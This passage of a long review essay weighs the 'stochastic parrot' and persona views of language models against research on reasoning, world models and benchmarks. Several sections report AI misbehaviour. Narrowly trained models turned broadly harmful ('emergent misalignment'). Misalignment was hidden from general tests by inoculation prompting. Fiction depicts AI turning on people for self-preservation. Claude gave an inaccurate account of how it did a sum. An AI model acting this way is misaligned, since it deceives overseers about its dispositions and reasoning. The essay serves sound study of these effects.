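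Marks and colleagues made the bolder claim that the predictor-persona view still broadly holds after post-training. They argue that much of post-training may draw out abilities the base model already has, and that reusing characters the model can already simulate is an easy way for training to produce the behaviour developers reward. The evidence on the first point is mixed. One study found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pre-training data, while another found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability to solve them from scratch.

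They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training, and they leave open whether some goal-directed behaviour might come from outside the Assistant. Their impression is that the view did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reported the contrary impression that the characters were becoming less coherent as models became more capable. Both are informal judgments by people with long experience of the systems, and neither is based on measurement.

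### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence for the view comes from experiments on personality rather than tests of ability. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code that users had not asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Others have produced it by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

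An example with invented numbers shows how the formula above accounts for this. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 1% probability that it is a saboteur. A careful programmer writes insecure code 1% of the time and a saboteur 50%. One insecure example raises the probability of the saboteur to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. A saboteur is also likely to say hostile things about subjects other than code, so the model becomes more likely to say them too.

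If the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, a careful programmer would also comply, so the response no longer suggests that a saboteur wrote it. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. This is good evidence that what a model learns depends on the situation in which a behaviour appears as well as the behaviour itself.

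Other experiments produced characters that were odd rather than malicious. Betley and colleagues trained one model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it went on to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38. Another model learned to speak like the good Terminator of the second film, but it behaved like the evil one when a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film. A general decline in quality or caution would not explain these results.

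None of the early texts clearly predicted emergent misalignment. Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues, had written about what a model infers from its prompt. Predicting Betley's result also requires the premise that training on a response changes the presumed character much as reading it in a prompt would. Someone who had added that premise in 2023 would have had a good forecast. Instead, the explanation came after the result. The explanation of inoculation prompting also came after researchers had demonstrated the technique in 2025.

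*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a study in which inoculation prompting hid the misalignment from general tests but left it in place for prompts resembling the training examples. This makes inoculation prompting a less reassuring remedy. Marks and colleagues can accommodate the result because they describe a range of Assistants that shifts with context, but that flexibility makes their view harder to refute. *Knowingly Wrong* also mentions a case in which misalignment followed from reinforcement learning whose rewards involved no harmful content. It is less obvious what that training would have implied about the Assistant's character.

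Soligo and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't require characters. They argue that models learn to be broadly harmful because training finds that solution more easily than harmfulness confined to one subject. The two explanations are compatible, since a villain character the model had already learned might be what makes the broad solution easy to find. But ease of learning does not by itself explain why a model trained on old names for birds should give the wrong number of US states, and the persona account does.

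Measurement is also a problem, because a single misalignment rate is weak evidence that a particular character has taken over. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with almost identical rates can misbehave in quite different ways. Rates also depend on which program judges the answers and where researchers set the threshold, and it can be hard to distinguish a malicious model from one that training has simply made worse.

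### Characters inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the characters inside the networks. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a trait can correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. Researchers can add that direction to the state while the model runs, which they call steering, and this should strengthen the trait.

Wang and colleagues found what they called a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which became more active after training caused emergent misalignment. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Chen and colleagues found similar directions, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Both prompts and training could move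 a model along these directions, which supports the premise that training changes a character in something like the way a prompt does. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey comparing six studies of emergent misalignment, describes a recurring pattern in which a simple internal feature carries the misalignment and researchers can manipulate it.

Lu and colleagues found a direction, the Assistant axis, with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professional characters. Pushing a model toward the other end could make it behave as if it were not an AI, and emotional conversations could also cause it to drift that way. The axis already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent human characters with qualities like the Assistant's.

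The early texts deserve some credit here. Andreas claimed in 2022 that models represent the presumed author and that this representation controls what they write. Persona vectors are what one would hope to find if the claim also held for larger models and for character traits. Shanahan and colleagues wrote that a chatbot draws its character from the people and stories in its training data, which fits the finding that the Assistant axis already exists before post-training. Neither said that a single direction would be enough, and a model could represent personality this way even if the rest of the persona view were false.

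There are two reasons for caution. First, Marks and colleagues point out that the features a model keeps from pre-training may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, in which case studies will tend to find them and miss whatever is new. The second reason comes from the experiment on risky financial advice, where the training lowered the Llama model's score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model with a direction for honesty taken from the original model. The more effective of two versions raised the score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of the model's answers were still misaligned. The old direction still worked, as the persona view would suggest. But some answers remained misaligned even though honesty rose well above its original level, which fits a collection of adjustable traits at least as well as it fits one coherent villainous persona.

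### Stories about dangerous AI

In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues made a forecast that clearly came before its test. They observed that fiction is full of machines that turn on people to save themselves, and that a model that has learned from such stories might play the part. They warned that "life will imitate art". In 2025, nostalgebraist extended the concern to what researchers write about misaligned models. As one reader understood the argument, many possible characters would behave well throughout post-training, some of them deceptively, and text about misaligned AI affects which of these characters a model ends up with.

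The commenter evhub agreed with nearly all of nostalgebraist's essay but doubted that discussing future problems with AI has a substantial effect. Because people with otherwise similar views disagreed about this forecast, it is more informative than one that everybody shared.

In 2026 Tice and colleagues varied how much pre-training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. According to Marks and colleagues, the assistant behaved worse after post-training when more of the text described bad behaviour, and better when more of it described good behaviour. This confirms the direction of the effect, which would be unexpected if post-training simply overwrote whatever came before. It doesn't settle the disagreement with evhub, because the experimenters deliberately increased the amount of such text, and the effect of the ordinary quantity of fiction and research on the internet could still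 be small.

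## Questions about the world answered from text alone

Bender and Koller supported their argument about form and meaning with stories that describe particular tasks, and anyone can give those tasks to a later model. Other critics named specific questions that they thought a model could never learn to answer from text. Results on these tasks and questions are easier to judge than the argument itself, which implies little about test scores.

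### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. The octopus then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, and Bender and Koller ask how long it can fool A.

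The octopus can manage small talk, so if A admires a sunset, it can reply that the sunset reminds it of lava lamps. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to praise A's inventions, so it answers "Cool idea! Great job!" Bender and Koller think this might satisfy A, but only because A would supply the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words with real things, as well as reasoning and some inventiveness.

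Bender and Koller tried the bear message on a public demonstration of GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Bender's lecture slides show another GPT-2 reply, "The bear is chasing me!" An appendix to the paper describes a second attempt with a more elaborate prompt, whose results they found entertaining but no more helpful to A. In the same appendix, they had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. They concluded that GPT-2 could not solve the problem and argued that no pure language model could.

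That last remark is a stated forecast, and it failed almost immediately. Brown and colleagues released their GPT-3 results in May 2020, after Bender and Koller's final text was due but before the conference. GPT-3, a pure language model, got every two-digit addition right when its prompt included worked examples. The forecast was about solving the problem, so this result refutes it even if adding numbers does not amount to understanding them.

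Current chatbots answer the bear question with ordinary safety advice. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic because the web has plenty of pages about bears. The octopus had read only the messages of two people who may never have mentioned a bear, whereas a modern model is trained on text from millions of people, some of whom know how to deal with bears. The amount of text evidently makes a great deal of difference to giving useful advice, although Bender and Koller held that it makes none to learning meaning.

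Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, still illustrated the bear scene with the GPT-2 replies, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. She also asked whether you could learn Thai in the National Library of Thailand if you had unlimited time but nobody to talk to, and someone had removed every document containing pictures or any language other than Thai. You could look for short sequences that recur everywhere and guess that they are grammatical words, or find a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. Bender answers that only the strategies that bring in outside information work.

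This is probably right about how stuck a human reader would feel. But the library story, unlike the bear story, doesn't predict that the reader will fail at any task. Someone who had absorbed the patterns of every book there might give good Thai answers to Thai questions and still not know what the words were about. The two sides disagree about that possibility.

### Running a program without a computer

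Bender and Koller's other test concerns Java, a programming language. They imagine training a language model only on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Someone then gives the model a program and asks for its output. Bender and Koller say this would be an unfair test, because the training data don't show what programs do when they run. They think it is unfair for the same reason to train a model on English text and expect it to learn meaning.

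Ordinary web text does not meet their condition. Tutorials print the result underneath the code, documentation lists example calls with the values they return, and people asking for help paste in their error messages. A unit test may specify that adding 3 and 5 should give 8. Even bare code contains clues, since programmers mostly publish code that works. For instance, a loop over a list of *n* items nearly always counts from 0 and stops before *n*, which is evidence that Java numbers list items from 0. Nobody who builds a commercial model has a reason to remove all this information, so the success of such models does not test the strict claim about Java.

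Researchers have separately measured how well models trained on ordinary text predict a program's output. For *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) assembled 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In an example of this kind of task from *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025), a function splits a piece of text into letters, adds one more item to the end and rejoins them. Given "bcksrut" and "g", it should return "bcksrutg". The string is nonsense, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answer and has to apply the steps.

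GPT-4 predicted a program's output correctly 81% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 46% for Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta. In the reverse task, finding an input that would produce a given output, they scored 75% and 50%. These results are hard to explain if the models only store and recombine familiar strings. Still, GPT-4 got about one in five outputs wrong on programs that a computer runs without error, and Gu and colleagues found simple programs that it failed consistently. They also found that many models with high scores for writing short programs had not improved correspondingly at predicting what programs do.

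The test was easier than its name suggests. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a version of Code Llama wrote the functions, and the benchmark's creators then filtered out any that needed complex arithmetic or many steps. Correct answers therefore show that a model can follow a short procedure, but it might still lose track of the steps in a long one.

Later tests cover the steps of a program's execution as well as its result. *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes one, REval, in which a model must predict whether a particular line will run, what value a variable has afterwards, and which line runs next. A model that guessed the output from how a function looks would have more trouble with these questions. The paper used reinforcement learning to improve such predictions, and its version of a 7-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o at predicting inputs and outputs. This kind of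 training gives a model information about what programs do, which makes its situation even less like the octopus's.

### Common sense, a moving table and a stubborn man

Critics who had not worked on the parrot paper also tested GPT-3 on everyday situations. Marcus and Davis published the results of 157 tests from August 2020 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. In one, a lawyer due in court finds that his suit is stained but has a clean and stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court.

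By 2022 the same questions often got sensible answers, and some critics suspected that people were correcting the answers by hand. *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022) pointed out that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to label data for further training, and suggested that they were making these corrections. This was a reasonable suspicion for questions that critics had already published, but 40 people cannot prepare answers to everything users might ask, so a broad improvement would need another explanation.

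*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports tests from June of that year. GPT-3 gave far fewer bizarre answers than in 2020 and mostly kept to the subject, though it still made subtler errors. Its answers had also become less variable. When two testers separately gave it the story of the lawyer, the first 15 words of the replies were identical except that one had "court attire" and the other "attire for court". Because the randomness setting was fairly high, this uniformity suggests that later training had narrowed what the model would say. It doesn't show whether the model had learned more about the world or had only become less likely to write nonsense.

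Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much more definite prediction in a podcast interview in January 2022. He believed that no text explains that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, and he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. The following year, GPT-4 could correctly say what happens to the object.

LeCun stated this forecast clearly, and it was wrong. People write about spilling drinks when somebody bumps a table, and a model can combine many such accounts, even if LeCun was right that hardly anybody writes the fact down. The interview put the answer on the web, so a careful tester would change the objects and the setting. His more general view, that people learn most of what they know about the physical world by seeing and touching it, doesn't depend on this example.

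In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 New York Times essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that a program might well misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". It means that other people can't usefully talk to John, but they thought a program might take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Later chatbots give the right reading when asked. This counts only mildly against the forecast, because "might well" is a hedge. Linguists had also discussed this sentence in print since the 1980s, so a model could have learned the explanation along with the sentence, and new sentences with the same structure make a better test.

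The same essay held that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain. Its example was a falling apple, where explaining the fall would mean stating that any such object would fall, and why. Current models readily produce that explanation in words, but researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether a model uses anything like it.

### A board that the model never saw

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A transcript of a game lists the squares the players chose, in order, but not which discs changed colour. Someone who has only the transcript must work out the position to know which moves are legal.

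In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello games, without giving it the rules or a board. The model, Othello-GPT, has 25 million parameters and predicts a legal move more than 99% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, they removed nearly a quarter of the possible games, all with the same opening move, from the data and trained another version. It still made almost no illegal moves in the removed games.

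Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network using probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal state. The probes could recover the contents of each square. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a bird that overhears people calling out their moves and begins to call out legal ones itself. Near the bird are two sorts of seeds, laid out in a grid that matches the game in progress. The grid might be a by-product that the bird ignores, so the best test is to move a seed and see whether the bird's next call changes. The researchers did the equivalent by altering the model's internal state to represent a different position, and its predicted moves changed accordingly (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

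At first only fairly complicated probes worked, which raised the worry that the probes were doing the calculation themselves. Nanda and colleagues found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and doesn't directly record whether it is black or white. Let *m* be +1 for a disc owned by the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the colour is then

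$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives their product. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, the probes worked, and adding or subtracting the corresponding directions was enough to control the model's moves.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that different models had learned similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews evidence that OthelloGPT first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves, and that even a single-layer network forms some representation of the board.

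These experiments refute the general claim that a system trained only to predict sequences cannot form a model of whatever produced them. The board is outside the transcript, much as the islands are outside the telegrams. Othello is a very favourable case, though, because a complete transcript determines where every disc is, whereas no amount of English determines what is on an island. The network's method may also be less tidy than the word "model" suggests, since researchers who studied it in 2024 described it as a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that together usually get the board right.

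### A rhyme and a sum inside a commercial model

Othello-GPT is a toy model, so evidence from a model that people use is more relevant. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation built from interpretable features, followed how these features affected each other, and checked the results by changing features in the original model.

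In one experiment the model had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The model was therefore choosing the last word in advance and writing the line to end with it, although its original training had scored only one token at a time.

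"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the rough size of the answer, around 92. Another works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together these give 95. If someone asks the model how it did the sum, it describes carrying the 1, as a school textbook would, though it did not use that method. The finding gives some support to each side. The model had learned a procedure for addition, which is unexpected on the most dismissive version of the parrot view, but its account of what it did matched what people write about addition.

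Lindsey and colleagues said their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these may be unusually clear cases. Planning a rhyme is also different from having a communicative intent. Bender and Koller separate ability from intent in their own story, where the octopus wants company and lacks only knowledge of the islands. The Claude study does not establish that the model wants to tell its reader anything, so it does not refute the claim that the model has no such intent.

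### Maps with impossible streets

A language model can give the right answers and still have a poor model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave valid turns. To test whether the models had learned a map, the researchers checked whether they allowed exactly the same onward journeys after different routes to the same junction. The models often failed this test. The researchers also reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, and it contained streets that do not exist, some of them running over others. Closing 1% of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

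A driver with a real map could handle most detours, so the models' failure on them is a practical problem as well as a sign of an odd internal map. It also shows why high accuracy on familiar journeys was a bad guide to what the models had learned.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues turned to planets. They trained a model to predict orbits, which it did very accurately. Then they gave it a small amount of new data about the forces on planets and looked at how it extrapolated, on the reasoning that a model which had worked out Newton's laws should pick up forces easily. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance:

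$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The formula that best fitted the model's predictions was nonsensical. The researchers applied the same test to Othello and found that models tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. This suggests that the models don't necessarily rely on the full board when they learn something new. That is consistent with the earlier probes, which show that information about the board is present in the models and affects their moves.

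*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) asked why the orbit model had failed, given that even 20 billion tokens of training data had not produced a representation of gravity. Johannes Kepler had described the shapes of orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. A predictor that can see a planet's whole path can do what Kepler did and fit an ellipse. It doesn't need the force. But if *a* is the planet's acceleration and Δ*t* the time between observations, the next position also follows approximately from the last two:

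$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

A predictor given only the recent past cannot fit the whole curve and has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. When the researchers restricted the network's input in this way, and also made its predictions smoother and more stable, it developed a representation of Newton's force. The first model therefore failed because it had learned an easier way to predict orbits and nothing in its training favored another, not because of a limit on what can be learned from prediction.

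## Reasoning benchmarks and altered problems

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from US school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks and colleagues released it in March 2021, the same month as the stochastic-parrot paper. The best model they tested solved 6.9% of the problems. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the rate they had seen, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The newsletter Import AI (2021) put "The unbeatable MATH benchmark" in its headline that month.

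### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid for a forecasting contest on MATH and three other benchmarks, including MMLU, a 57-subject exam that GPT-3 had been tested on in 2020. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their predictions for the end of June 2022 with the best published results.

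| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters had expected MATH to pass 50% only in 2025. Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic, and he thought most machine-learning researchers would have guessed lower still. The miss looked worse because Google happened to publish the record-setting model, Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. Progress was slower than expected on only one benchmark, which tested resistance to deliberate tampering.

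Forecasters did better once they had seen Minerva. In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) at first gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. By June 2023 the best score had already reached 69.6%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), close to the middle of the range he had published a year before. Barnett (2021) had put the same question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, and it resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

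Scores also rose on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. A version of GPT-3 trained on such problems solved about a third of them, and GPT-4 solved 92% in 2023. With little room left for improvement on either test, researchers turned to the International Mathematical Olympiad and to research-level collections such as FrontierMath. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal, though neither solved the sixth.

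By 2026, people were forecasting whether AI could publish research. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a January 2026 prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Within months, its author believed the prediction had failed, but on closer inspection decided the case was more ambiguous.

Neither the parrot view nor the persona view included a figure for MATH, so the contest is not a direct test of either. It does show how little most informed people expected in 2021. Anyone who argued that models would be bad at competition mathematics because they lacked understanding was wrong, but so were many others. Hendrycks and colleagues were closer to right than their figure of 10³⁵ suggests. They concluded that size alone would not be enough and that new methods were needed, and much of the improvement did come from new methods.

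### Writing out the steps

Minerva wrote out its working before it gave an answer. Wei and colleagues (2022), at Google, had popularised this technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight examples with worked solutions in the prompt, where earlier researchers had given the answers alone. This raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, from 18% to 57% with no further training. Other researchers soon found that the words "let's think step by step" had a similar effect without any examples.

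Writing out intermediate steps helps because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Suppose a user asks for 351 × 373 and the model answers at once. It has to calculate three partial products and add them in one pass through the network, before it writes the first digit. If it instead writes 351 × 300 = 105,300, then 351 × 70 = 24,570, then 351 × 3 = 1,053, each pass does only a small part of the calculation, and every result becomes part of the input for the next pass. Adding the three gives 130,923. For a longer problem, the model can write more steps and so do more calculation.

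The same point can be made in terms of probability. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and a sequence of written steps *s*:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_s P(s \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, s)$$

A model may be bad at estimating the left side directly, because its training data rarely contain that question next to its answer. But the factors on the right can be easy to estimate, because each step resembles many steps that people have written down. A predictor can use this method without any change in what it is trained to do.

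Worked examples seem to help because the model writes out the content of the steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues found that when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. Writing a row of dots in place of the steps didn't help either. Someone who holds the persona view might instead say that worked examples call up a more careful character, but such a character would presumably have been careful even when the reasoning came after the answer.

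Researchers then began to train models to do this unprompted. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* dates the change to the release of o1 in late 2024. The most capable models now write a reasoning trace before they respond, as *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This affects how to read all the evidence below, because a finding about a model that answers immediately may not hold for the same model when it writes a trace first.

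### Contamination

The problems and solutions in MATH and GSM8K are public, and developers train models on much of the public internet. If test questions or answers get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memorization. This can happen even in well-meant work. The most accurate version of the system that held the MATH record in June 2023 scored about 10 points higher than the record-holding version, but Steinhardt had to disqualify it because its makers had trained it on data the contest rules did not allow.

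To test for contamination, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned over a thousand new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K questions tended to drop more. The leading models dropped very little. Contamination therefore raised some models' scores, but it explains only a small part of the rise in GSM8K scores from a third to over 90%.

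Competitions set new questions every year, so the 2025 Olympiad results are much harder to dismiss as memorization than a MATH score. But a new exam may also be easier or harder than the last one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that on AIME, a US competition, people scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 but models scored lower. This suggests that some models had seen the 2024 problems. Without the human scores, nobody could have told whether the models did worse for that reason or because the 2025 exam was harder.

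Researchers can also write programs that generate problems with different names, numbers or task lengths. This gives them an endless supply and lets them vary one thing at a time. No model's training data contains the answers to every version, but all models have been trained on text that explains how to solve common types of problem.

### School problems with new numbers and stray facts

The parrot view implied that performance would collapse when problems departed from the training data, as BERT's had when researchers removed the telltale words. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested this on school arithmetic by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Several small open models lost a few points or more, while GPT-4o barely changed. Scores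 also varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, partly by chance. A model that gets 95% right in the long run will usually score between 91 and 99 on a set of that size.

Scores fell further when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models, including the small reasoning model o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Accuracy on such questions fell by up to about 65% for the weakest models and by around 17 points for o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model at the time.

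One would expect a system to subtract the kiwis if it had learned that numbers in school problems are there to be used. The mistake shows that the model relied on the usual form of such problems more than the sums require, but not that it has no grasp of the situation, since schoolchildren make the same mistake for the same reason. The parrot view was useful in leading people to look for this reliance.

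Later models were less fragile but still failed on some altered problems. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues rewrote difficult MATH problems so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for o1-mini and 13 for a Gemini reasoning model, and some of the errors came from applying the old method. For models from late 2025 and 2026, the best evidence is indirect. A system that solved five new Olympiad problems is probably not easily misled by new numbers or a stray remark, but the evidence is weaker for remarks because Olympiad problems seldom contain misleading ones.

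### Ciphers and the pull of likely sentences

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the most careful case for a lasting effect of next-token prediction, without relying on the word "parrot". The researchers reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, and better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

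A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by swapping in unlikely words of the same length, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. They then gave GPT-4 the encoded sentences from all three sets to decode.

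| Task given to GPT-4 | Favoured case | Other case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51%, ordinary sentences | 13%, shuffled words |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97%, ordinary sentences | 53%, shuffled words |
| Join one letter from each word | 76%, first letters | 3%, second letters |
| Multiply and add | 33%, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 0%, a similar formula with no use |
| Sort words | 80%, alphabetical | 32%, reverse alphabetical |
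| Sort numbers | 82%, ascending | 80%, descending |

The last row is a useful control because both ways of sorting numbers are common in text, and there the gap nearly disappears. Complexity doesn't account for the other results. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

The errors are as informative as the scores. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling, so that one of them read "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" A shift of 13 encodes the last word as "bjy". Moving each letter back 13 places, and continuing from z after a, turns b into o, j into w and y into l, which gives "owl". GPT-4 instead wrote the more likely word "own", which would have been encoded as "bja".

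A program that applied the rule would have no reason to make this mistake. A predictor does, because by Bayes' rule the most probable output depends on two things:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well a candidate fits the encoded letters, and the second measures how likely it is as a piece of English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network matches a letter correctly 95% of the time and gives each of the other 25 letters 0.2%. The final y then favours "owl" over "own" by 475 to 1. But if "own" is a thousand times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their", the two factors together favour "own" by about 2 to 1. If the network matched letters correctly 99% of the time, the y would favour "owl" by 2,475 to 1, and the two factors together would favour "owl", the correct answer.

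So a model's bias toward common sentences matters most when it applies the rule poorly. GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and it turned one of them into a well-known saying about excellence being a habit. A model that applied the rule perfectly would show no such bias, although it would still be a predictor.

Letting the model write out its steps reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that when models decoded shift ciphers step by step, accuracy fell as the shift got larger, as it would if each step carried some risk of error. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which suggests memory, and was higher when the answer was a likely one. The models were doing something like noisy reasoning while also relying on memory.

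*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of a model producing an English word when the correct answer was nonsense. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the rule correctly and answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should have been "rakibo", so the model got the first two letters right before going wrong.

McCoy and colleagues said they were claiming only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. Their prediction was a good one because it came before the test and could have failed. It is weaker as evidence for the parrot view over the persona view. On the persona view, the underlying system is also a predictor, and anyone who takes that seriously should expect the same errors. The cipher results count against the idea that GPT-4 had simply learned the general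 rule and was applying it.

### Whether reasoning models still show it

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1. It decoded 92% of ciphers with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, scoring 100% on first-letter acronyms (the common version) and 99.9% on second-letter acronyms (the rare one). The gap reopened when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. o1 also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though its scores were nearly the same.

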